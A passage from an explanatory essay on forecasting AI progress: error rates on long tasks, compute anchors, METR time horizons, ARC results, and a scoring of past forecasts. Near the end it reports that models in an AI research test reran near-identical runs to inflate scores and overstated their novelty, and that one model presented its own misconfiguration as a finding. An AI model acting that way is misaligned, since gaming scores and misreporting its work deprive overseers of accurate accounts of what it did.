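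Zhao then tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. A small reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, did a chain of simple calculations using numbers from lists in the prompt. It got all 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 when they were the first half of a 48-step task. Most of the difference came from the longer lists. A forecaster using the constant-rate formula would predict a 50% length of 121 steps from the short task, but only 50 from the first half of the long one. A second model showed a larger effect.

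Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total, looking up one number per turn, and edited the record of earlier turns to contain more or fewer errors. With more errors in the record, models that answered directly were less accurate at turn 100. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not. GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single response and Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432, though newer models have since replaced both of these 2025 models.

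The constant-rate model also leaves out recovery. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of its errors, only 0.1% of steps cause a lasting failure, and the 50% length is 693 steps instead of 69. Repairing 95% would double that length at the same error rate. METR's researchers read samples of failed runs and found that newer models adapted to mistakes much better than GPT-4, which had often repeated actions that didn't work.

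### What carries over from pretraining

Reinforcement learning doesn't change the architecture, so the limits on what a network can compute in a single pass still apply, though longer reasoning gives the model more passes. Within one model family, pretraining loss is still a reasonable guide to how well a model performs at the start of reinforcement learning, as the chess results suggest. The exponents for loss don't apply to the reinforcement learning score, which follows a different curve with its own ceiling.

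Gains on one model or subject are also a poor guide to gains on another. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same maths problems, and the two models' performance on many other tasks changed in opposite directions. When Clay and colleagues gave models random rewards on a narrow set of maths prompts, a Qwen model's maths scores rose, but an OLMo 3 model's score on school maths fell from 86% to about 32%. A forecaster should therefore test the specific base model on the specific task.

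The starting success rate is the easiest thing to measure. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at a problem, its success rate is probably below 1%, but it could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. In that case, the forecast should depend on whether developers can supply easier versions of the problem or give partial credit for incomplete solutions.

For long tasks, the forecaster should measure lasting failures at the intended length, with the tools the agent will have. Suppose an agent completes 37% of 500-step tasks, which corresponds to a lasting failure rate of 0.2% per step. Halving that rate would raise success to 61%. Reaching 99% would take a rate of 0.002%, a hundredth of the current rate.

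## Building a forecast over several years

Testing a current model on a task gives a forecaster evidence about that model, and perhaps about the next one in its family. To forecast further ahead, people usually estimate how much training compute an ability will require, and then when developers will have that much. They can estimate the date from trends in spending, chips and algorithms, but their estimate of the compute required always involves assumptions about what networks learn.

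### Compute estimates based on the brain

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. The main calculation has five steps:

- The human brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations per second. Cotra allowed ten times as many for an artificial network, or 10^16.
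- In the largest networks of the time, the number of operations per second grew in proportion to the number of parameters. Dividing by about 30 gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.
- A scaling law gives the number of training examples as 1,700 × P^0.8, where P is the number of parameters. That comes to about 6.5 × 10^14.
- Each example lasts for a "horizon length" of H seconds. This is roughly how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did better than a slightly different model.
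- The training compute is 10^16 × H × 6.5 × 10^14.

With H = 32 seconds, the product is 2 × 10^32 operations. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values, and reports somewhat lower medians:

| Typical horizon length | Median training compute |
|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 10^31 |
| 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| 1 year | 10^38 |

Cotra also gave some weight to three other anchors, based on the size of the human genome (3 × 10^33 operations), the computation in a human childhood (10^28) and the computation in all of evolution (10^41). The combined forecast gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100, according to Karnofsky's summary in *Forecasting transformative AI*.

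The scaling law for data is an assumption about learnability, and it turned out to matter little. The 2022 Chinchilla study used 20 tokens per parameter, which would give 6 × 10^15 examples, about nine times Cotra's figure.

The horizon length matters far more. Cotra argued that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, and SGD is less efficient than that. Training might therefore have to search for a model that is itself a good learner. Evolution selected animals for their ability to learn over whole generations, so comparing two candidate models might take months or years of experience.

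On the other hand, long tasks often break down into short ones, and a skill learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. Cotra thought, for example, that a large enough model trained on longer and longer arithmetic problems would probably learn to solve problems of any length. In experiments since then, transformers have often failed on problems longer than those they trained on, unless the format let them learn a single step that they could repeat.

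Cotra illustrated how much this matters using horizons from one second to 32 years, in tenfold steps. If 80% of the training examples can have the shortest horizon, 80% of the rest the next shortest, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If the share is 20% at each step, the average is 4.4 years. Compute is proportional to the average horizon, so the second case needs about 150,000 times as much. Cotra called horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty in these estimates.

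### Can theory rule out an architecture?

All these numbers assume that the methods of 2020 would work at some scale, which Jennifer Lin questioned in *A review of the Bio Anchors report* (2022). The Biological Anchors report had mentioned universal approximation as a reason to think deep learning could scale to transformative AI. Lin replied that the theorem is no evidence for this, because it is about which weights exist, not which function training finds.

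Lin proposed using an effective theory instead, an approximate formula for the function that a given architecture computes after training. Dan Roberts and Sho Yaida had helped develop one for feedforward networks, which pass each input through their layers once. In this theory, a trained network acts like a regression whose features have adapted to the data. A regression has no memory to use while computing an answer, so Lin argued that feedforward networks alone would not scale to transformative AI.

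A commenter objected that the argument does not cover recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next and handle text very differently. Lin agreed, and called the argument an example of how someone might rule out other architectures. The argument applies even less to today's models, which can write text, read it back and run code, and so have a memory outside the network. The point about universal approximation is still valid despite these limits.

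Lin also doubted that the evolution anchor is a safe upper limit. Repeating evolution's search would require a set of possible designs that contains a suitable one and that a computer can search efficiently, and nobody knows how to specify such a set. In the discussion of the review, one participant said that Lin put the chance that such a search would miss some essential ingredient of the brain at about 50%, and that Cotra put it at 10%. Lin accepted this description. If the calculation gives a 60% chance by some date assuming nothing is missing, the overall chance falls to 30% with Lin's figure and 54% with Cotra's.

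### From loss to text that passes for human

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, replaced the brain with a test of imitation. If an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, they reason, the model must be at least as competent as the scientist. Their method, the Direct Approach, calculates how low the loss must be for a model to pass. Take a paper of 10,000 tokens:

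- Measured in natural logarithms, the excess loss is roughly the evidence that each token gives a perfect judge about whether a person or the model wrote the text.
- The judge starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence, which is odds of 9 to 1. The logarithm of 9 is 2.2. The judge settles on the wrong answer 10% of the time, so the net evidence needed is 0.8 × 2.2, or about 1.76.
- Human judges miss most of the evidence. If they need 50 times as much text as a perfect judge, the total becomes 88.
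- The model therefore passes for 10,000 tokens if its excess loss is below 88/10,000, or about 0.009.
- In the original Chinchilla formula, reaching that loss takes a few hundred trillion parameters, about 4 × 10^17 tokens and roughly 10^33 operations.

This is an upper estimate, because a model can be competent without resembling a person. For example, a program that plays Go brilliantly may be easy to distinguish from a human player.

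Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* adjusts for this by moving each estimate closer to 10^25 operations, which turns 10^33 into about 5 × 10^30. Using this adjustment and trends in spending, chips and algorithms, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median year of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. Epoch AI presented this as an extrapolation, not as its overall view.

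The inputs to this calculation are weak. The main Chinchilla model used about 6 × 10^23 operations, and the calculation requires 10^33, more than a billion times as many. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula to the Chinchilla results and got different constants, which lower the requirement to about 6 × 10^30. The exponent for compute rises only from 0.154 to 0.178, but that makes a large difference over such a long extrapolation. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reports that this correction brings Epoch AI's forecast dates forward.

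The other inputs came mostly from a poll of Epoch AI's staff. The ranges were 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the required length of text and about 10 to 290 for the human judge's slowness. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the slowness by revealing text to volunteers one word at a time until they are 90% sure who wrote it.

A perfect judge would need only about 200 tokens to tell the example model's text from a scientist's, so the two still differ in many ways. The forecast relies on those differences being harmless, but a human judge might overlook a harmful one, such as a subtle error in a proof.

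### How the Biological Anchors inputs turned out

In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compared the inputs to Cotra's Bio Anchors report with later data. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023, had expected effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, because compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew 3.0-fold.

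Cotra's estimates were close on spending and the price of compute, but left out the growing length of training runs. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which the forecast put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. Cotra's main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match an older model halved every 16 months, equivalent to 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and acknowledged that this input had received the least research. Later work found that the measured rate of progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and the image task was easy.

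Suppose the requirement is 3 × 10^34 operations and the starting point is GPT-3, which used about 10^23 in 2020. Effective compute then reaches the requirement in 2041 if it grows 3.6-fold a year, or in 2031 if it grows 10.7-fold. This calculation leaves out the other anchors and any slowdown in spending. But when John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's full model, its estimate for human-level AI moved similarly, from 2043 to 2030.

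The gap between the medians for the short and long horizons equals almost 13 years of the growth Cotra expected. Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of horizon hardly mattered because the high and low anchors roughly cancel. They do cancel in the average, but this was partly luck.

Current models provide some evidence about the horizon. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. If algorithms have become three to six times as efficient each year since 2020, matching 10^26 operations today would take between 7 × 10^28 and 5 × 10^30 operations with 2020 methods. That range is below even Cotra's median for a 32-second horizon, yet the leading models can complete software tasks that take a person days. So for work that a program can check, training apparently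 doesn't need examples as long as the tasks.

### Extending the time-horizon trend

A forecaster can use METR's trend line without a theory of learned functions. The line tracks the length of the tasks that models complete half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in METR's November update, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached a task length of about one working week, and that the length was doubling every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, it had doubled every seven months.

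A working year is about 50 working weeks, so going from week-long tasks to year-long tasks takes about 5.6 doublings. Models would get there in about 20 months at the recent pace, in mid-2028, or in 40 months at the older pace, in early 2030.

However, the same proportional increase in the time tasks take people doesn't always add the same difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons took little improvement in the models, but the leading models are now well past the range where that was true.

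The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. In its January 2026 version, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

Using the line to forecast other kinds of work again requires an assumption about learning, namely that skills from checkable tasks carry over. The November update gives reason to doubt this. The models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

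The pace may also change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the speedup, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

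Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's estimate still moved some forecasts sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its forecasters now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Before METR's estimate, the forecaster with the shortest timelines gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

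### How much the exponent matters

A forecaster can combine these growth rates with a scaling exponent to calculate how long it takes to halve the excess loss. Halving it requires 64 times the effective compute if the exponent is 1/6, and 8 times if it is 1/3. Liu and Gore derive an exponent of 1/6 for compute and 1/3 for training data alone, so 1/3 is an optimistic case here.

Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. That is twice the figure in the retrospective. The number of years to halve the excess loss is:

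| What grows | Growth per year | Exponent 1/6 | Exponent 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 3.6 times | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency only | 6 times | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Both, with the retrospective's figures | 10.7 times | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Both, with Ho and colleagues' figure | 21.6 times | 1.4 | 0.7 |

Doubling the exponent always halves the time, and so does doubling the pace of progress, if pace means the yearly growth in the logarithm of effective compute. An acceleration like the one METR estimated at Anthropic could therefore matter as much as the gap between the two exponents.

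Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, although compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 58% of the yearly growth by Ho and colleagues' figure and slightly less than half by the retrospective's, so Kaplan's statement fits the higher estimate better. Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude models' training compute have typically been too high, which makes growth rates based on such estimates less certain.

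The table probably overstates how fast the loss will fall, because Ho and colleagues compared models by benchmark scores, which reinforcement learning can raise without lowering the loss. The table also treats better algorithms as a multiplier on compute. If a new design raises the exponent, its advantage grows with scale, so no single multiplier describes it.

### The theoretical result that would move a forecast most

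Suppose the excess loss is now 0.15 and the target is the 0.009 from the Direct Approach. At the fastest growth in the table, reaching the target takes about 5.5 years with an exponent of 1/6 and 2.8 years with 1/3, so the choice between these exponents changes the date by less than three years.

In both forecasts, the largest differences come from how long a stretch of work a model has to master as a whole. With an exponent of 1/6, changing the required length of text from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens moves the date by about nine years. In Cotra's calculation, the gap between the medians for the short and long horizons amounts to about five years at the same growth rate. If a model can build a research project out of short pieces and correct its mistakes along the way, the low figures are closer to the truth.

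A forecaster would therefore gain most from a theory that uses a model's training data and method to predict how far its skills carry over to tasks that are longer or harder to check than those it trained on. Such a theory would also show how far METR's trend applies to work that needs judgement. The closest existing result is a theorem by Xinting Huang and colleagues on when transformers can handle inputs twice as long as their training inputs. It covers only an idealized learner and a narrow class of simple tasks, so forecasters can't yet use it to estimate a horizon length.

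A proof that current methods can never produce some necessary ability would move the date even more. But the known limits on a single pass through a network don't apply to a model that can write out its steps and run code, so a forecaster has little reason to expect such a proof.

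## Scoring forecasts that rested on a view of what networks learn

People have often forecast that current methods can never produce some necessary ability, though nobody has proved this. Others have forecast that larger networks would overcome almost any weakness. Enough time has passed to check some of these forecasts.

### Rules for a fair score

A forecast is worth scoring if it has a date, follows from a stated view of what networks learn, and can be checked. The claim that "neural networks don't really understand" can't be checked, because no result would count against it.

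A forecast should also specify the system. In Dziri and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 usually failed to multiply four-digit numbers, so it was correct to say that GPT-4 couldn't do this reliably in a direct answer. The broader claim that language models can't do it stopped being true the next year, when o1 wrote out long chains of reasoning. That claim described the network correctly but assumed that developers would keep using it in the same way, which is a mistake about engineering rather than about what networks learn.

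Whether a forecast counts as correct can also depend on the measure used. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra clearly led Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks, but only tied with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A forecast of "a big improvement" could have counted as correct on the first index but not on the second.

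### The argument that networks only interpolate

According to a common argument, a network can interpolate between its training examples but can't extrapolate beyond them, so it is reliable only inside the region the data cover. The usual illustration is a network that fits points along a wave but fails to continue the wave beyond them. The courier network likewise fails when it keeps adding 3 euros a kilometre on trips longer than any in its training data.

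A version from 2021 concluded that no amount of data or compute would fix this, so scaling up existing methods would not make human thought obsolete. As a test, it predicted that a GPT model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier would never produce a transistor design, even though the basic physics was already in print.

The argument describes small networks on simple curves well, but "inside the region" means little when each example has many inputs. If each example consists of 1,000 independent numbers and there are 1,000 training examples, a new example has a 99.8% chance of falling between the smallest and largest training values on any one number, but only a 14% chance (0.998^1000) of doing so on all 1,000. By this standard, 86% of new examples require extrapolation, although a network may handle them well.

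Networks can also handle inputs clearly outside the range of their training data. Transformers that could write out a single step and repeat it solved parity problems much longer than any they were trained on. Each step of a long problem looked like a step they had seen in training, so they didn't have to continue a curve. The claim that networks never extrapolate is therefore false, but it is still a fair warning about networks that have to answer without writing out steps.

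The forecast about human thought is too vague to score. The transistor test is much better, but it needs a capable model trained on the limited supply of old text. The 2021 argument also favoured neural ordinary differential equations, a rival design that treats a network's computation as continuous change over time, but transformers have kept their lead.

A popular reply at the time was that networks can approximate any function, including the one that extrapolates correctly, but that ability is no evidence that training will find that function. A better reply was that pretraining could teach a network which kinds of patterns tend to continue.

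### Chollet and the ARC tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher who co-founded the organisation ARC Prize, made the more precise claim that making models bigger gives them more skills but not intelligence, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. He compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

Chollet designed tests of this ability. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 puts more weight on combining rules. At least two members of the public solved each of its tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules.

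In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2. Scores then rose quickly, according to ARC Prize (2025), ARC Prize's *Results* and Buntz's news report on GPT-6 Astra (2026):

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | |
| November 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | 0.5% |
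| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100% |

Chollet was largely right about pretraining. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI built mainly by scaling up pretraining, scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder also reports that he credited recent progress to test-time adaptation, in which a system adapts to a problem while working on it. The models that later did well on ARC-AGI-2 reason at length before they answer, so he identified the kind of change that mattered.

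Chollet was less successful on timing. In a 2024 interview, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) by five to ten years (revisited in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Nobody can observe what would have happened without OpenAI, but the scores of systems built around language models rose from 3% to 92.5% on his own test in 14 months. According to Pixel Magazine, he said in September 2026 that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted, and he brought his AGI forecast forward.

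ARC Prize predicted that AI would need many more actions than people to solve the games in ARC-AGI-3. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with OpenAI's set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still doesn't consider Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

GPT-6 has two ARC-AGI-3 scores because ARC Prize tested Astra with two kinds of software around the model. In the standard set-up, where Astra scored 62.7%, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write between moves. OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and with it Astra scored 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits OpenAI's software for the higher score. The software explains the gap between Astra's two scores, but not the improvement over GPT-5.6, which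 scored 7.8% in the standard set-up. A forecast for ARC-AGI-3 therefore has to specify the set-up.

Astra's notes on the games, written in a compact shorthand such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", have also revived an older dispute over whether AI needs symbolic models of the world. Gary Marcus, a critic of relying on neural networks alone, had argued for years that it does, and his *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls the result vindicating. The result supports the claim that symbols help with such tasks, but not the stronger claim that engineers have to build them in, because Astra developed the shorthand while playing. Marcus also predicted many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, a forecast that later tests could check.

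### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, researchers at Apple claimed in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) to have found a limit in reasoning models themselves. They gave several such models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four puzzles that can be made any size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

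On every puzzle, the models' accuracy fell to almost zero once the puzzle was large enough. Near that point the models also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the test measured the ability to write out a long list of moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models had very high accuracy when asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The comment also points out that a long solution doesn't make a puzzle hard, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi is trivial to choose.

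A small, constant error rate would produce a similar collapse. If a model gets each move wrong 1% of the time, it solves the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 8% with eight and about once in 29,000 attempts with ten. But a constant rate doesn't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. In a river-crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution, it went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger river-crossing puzzles.

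The programming test also has a weakness, because the models may have recalled one of the many Tower of Hanoi programs in textbooks and on websites. Their success shows that a model with tools could solve the puzzle, but not that it could carry out the algorithm on its own.

The Apple results were a sound measurement of what early reasoning models could do without tools, but calling the barriers fundamental was a mistake. Later in 2025, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps of a different task in a single response, twice as many as the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi requires.

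### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen set out the opposite view in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay written after GPT-3's release. It argues that intelligence comes from simple networks and learning methods applied to varied experience at a large enough scale. In its account, a network first learns shortcuts and memorizes examples, because these are easy to represent. With enough varied data, memorizing takes up too much room, and the simplest accurate model of arithmetic is arithmetic itself. This is the same trade-off between length and accuracy as in a two-part code.

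The essay's central prediction, that loss would keep falling along a power law well beyond GPT-3, came true. It also predicted further scaling, perhaps by a factor of 100 to 1,000. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26, or at most about 320 times as many.

Other predictions did worse or are hard to check. The essay predicted that benchmarks such as WinoGrande, which tests the use of common sense to interpret pronouns, would be solved by the time models had 10 trillion parameters, but leading developers rarely publish parameter counts. GPT-4 was larger than GPT-3 but still couldn't multiply four-digit numbers reliably, so more scale had not yet replaced shortcuts with a general rule. The essay also predicted that GPT-3 probably wouldn't set off an arms race between developers, but one followed.

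Scale was also only part of the cause. If algorithms became three to six times as efficient each year, six years of progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by between 729 and 47,000. Even the low figure is more than twice the actual 320-fold growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for between 35% and 47% of the combined gain. This split is rough, because some better methods help only in large models, and researchers need compute to find them.

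OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's abilities to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The prediction that scale alone would be enough therefore looks wrong, or at least it looks as if scale alone would have taken longer. But the essay also predicted that better methods would make models much more powerful. Its broader prediction, that general learning methods with far more compute would keep producing more capable models, was more accurate than the forecasts that networks had reached their limits.

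### New proofs and familiar ideas

"Extrapolation" has two senses, and the evidence for each is different. A system extrapolates beyond the range of its inputs when it handles, say, longer numbers than any in its training data. It extrapolates beyond known ideas when it produces a method or explanation that nobody had before. A pocket calculator does the first for any numbers that fit on its display but never does the second. A mathematician can do the second without the first, by having a new idea about a problem stated in ordinary words.

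In the autumn of 2026, AI systems helped settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that the proof compiles in Lean, which checks every step, and that a draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports an AI-made proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, whose written version runs to 1,147 pages.

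No training data contained these proofs, so systems built on neural networks can produce results beyond what people already know. That refutes the strongest form of the interpolation argument. The proofs don't establish how original the ideas in them are, because a new theorem can come from a new idea or from a very long combination of known ones. The length of the Riemann draft fits either explanation.

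*An Evolutionary Epistemology of Post-Training* argues that this distinction undervalues what models do. It compares reinforcement learning with evolution. The model produces variations, a checker keeps those that work, and the process creates knowledge that was not in the original data. This account fits mathematics well because Lean can reject a wrong step immediately.

The evidence from AI research is less favourable. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for slower training, and apparently by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique didn't help. Both models repeated nearly identical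 runs so that random variation would improve their scores, and both exaggerated how new their work was.

The models had trouble both coming up with research ideas and carrying them out. The human method was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, yet neither fully matched its results.

Tests on ordinary work also support Marcus's forecast about open-ended work, at least for now. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. The best two met 65% of the requirements on average and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models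 met the standard for employees on any task. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an intermediate case. An AI system made a piece of graphics-chip code over 15% faster than the best human versions, using a strategy that expert engineers judged to be like the best human ones "but executed better". Humans, by contrast, came up with the optimizer Muon, which cut the training time of a small language model by 21%.

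Models therefore seem to go furthest beyond their training data when they can quickly check each attempt. A training experiment may take hours and give a noisy result, while Lean can check many proof steps in that time, with a definite result for each. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the models in the invention test were older than those behind the autumn proofs, and Epoch AI compared them with only one human method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also finds that agents lack creativity and judgment, but leaves open how quickly targeted training could change this.

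### Which claims have predicted well

Claims with explicit conditions have held up best. The limits on what a transformer can compute in a single pass still hold, because the theorems specify the architecture and the number of steps. The scaling law for loss has also held up, since it describes a measured quantity and doesn't depend on which abilities appear. Cotra's Biological Anchors report greatly underestimated the pace of algorithmic progress, but readers could locate the error because the report gave each input separately.

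Forecasts that AI would never do something have the worst record. They usually started from a real weakness and assumed nobody would find a way around it. A forecaster can make better use of the same evidence by asking what change in method would remove the weakness. Chollet's diagnosis suggested letting models adapt during a task, and the Apple results suggested letting them run code.

Measured weaknesses may not all disappear as fast as those on the ARC tests. Answers to those tests are scored automatically, so developers can practise on similar tasks and see at once whether a change helps. Famous forecasts are also a biased sample, because bold claims that fail attract more attention than modest ones that prove correct.

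A forecaster could write this about inventing training methods: "No model released before July 2027 will match a human training method it has not seen, given 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access." The forecast might be wrong, but it is clear which models it covers, what would count against it and when to check.
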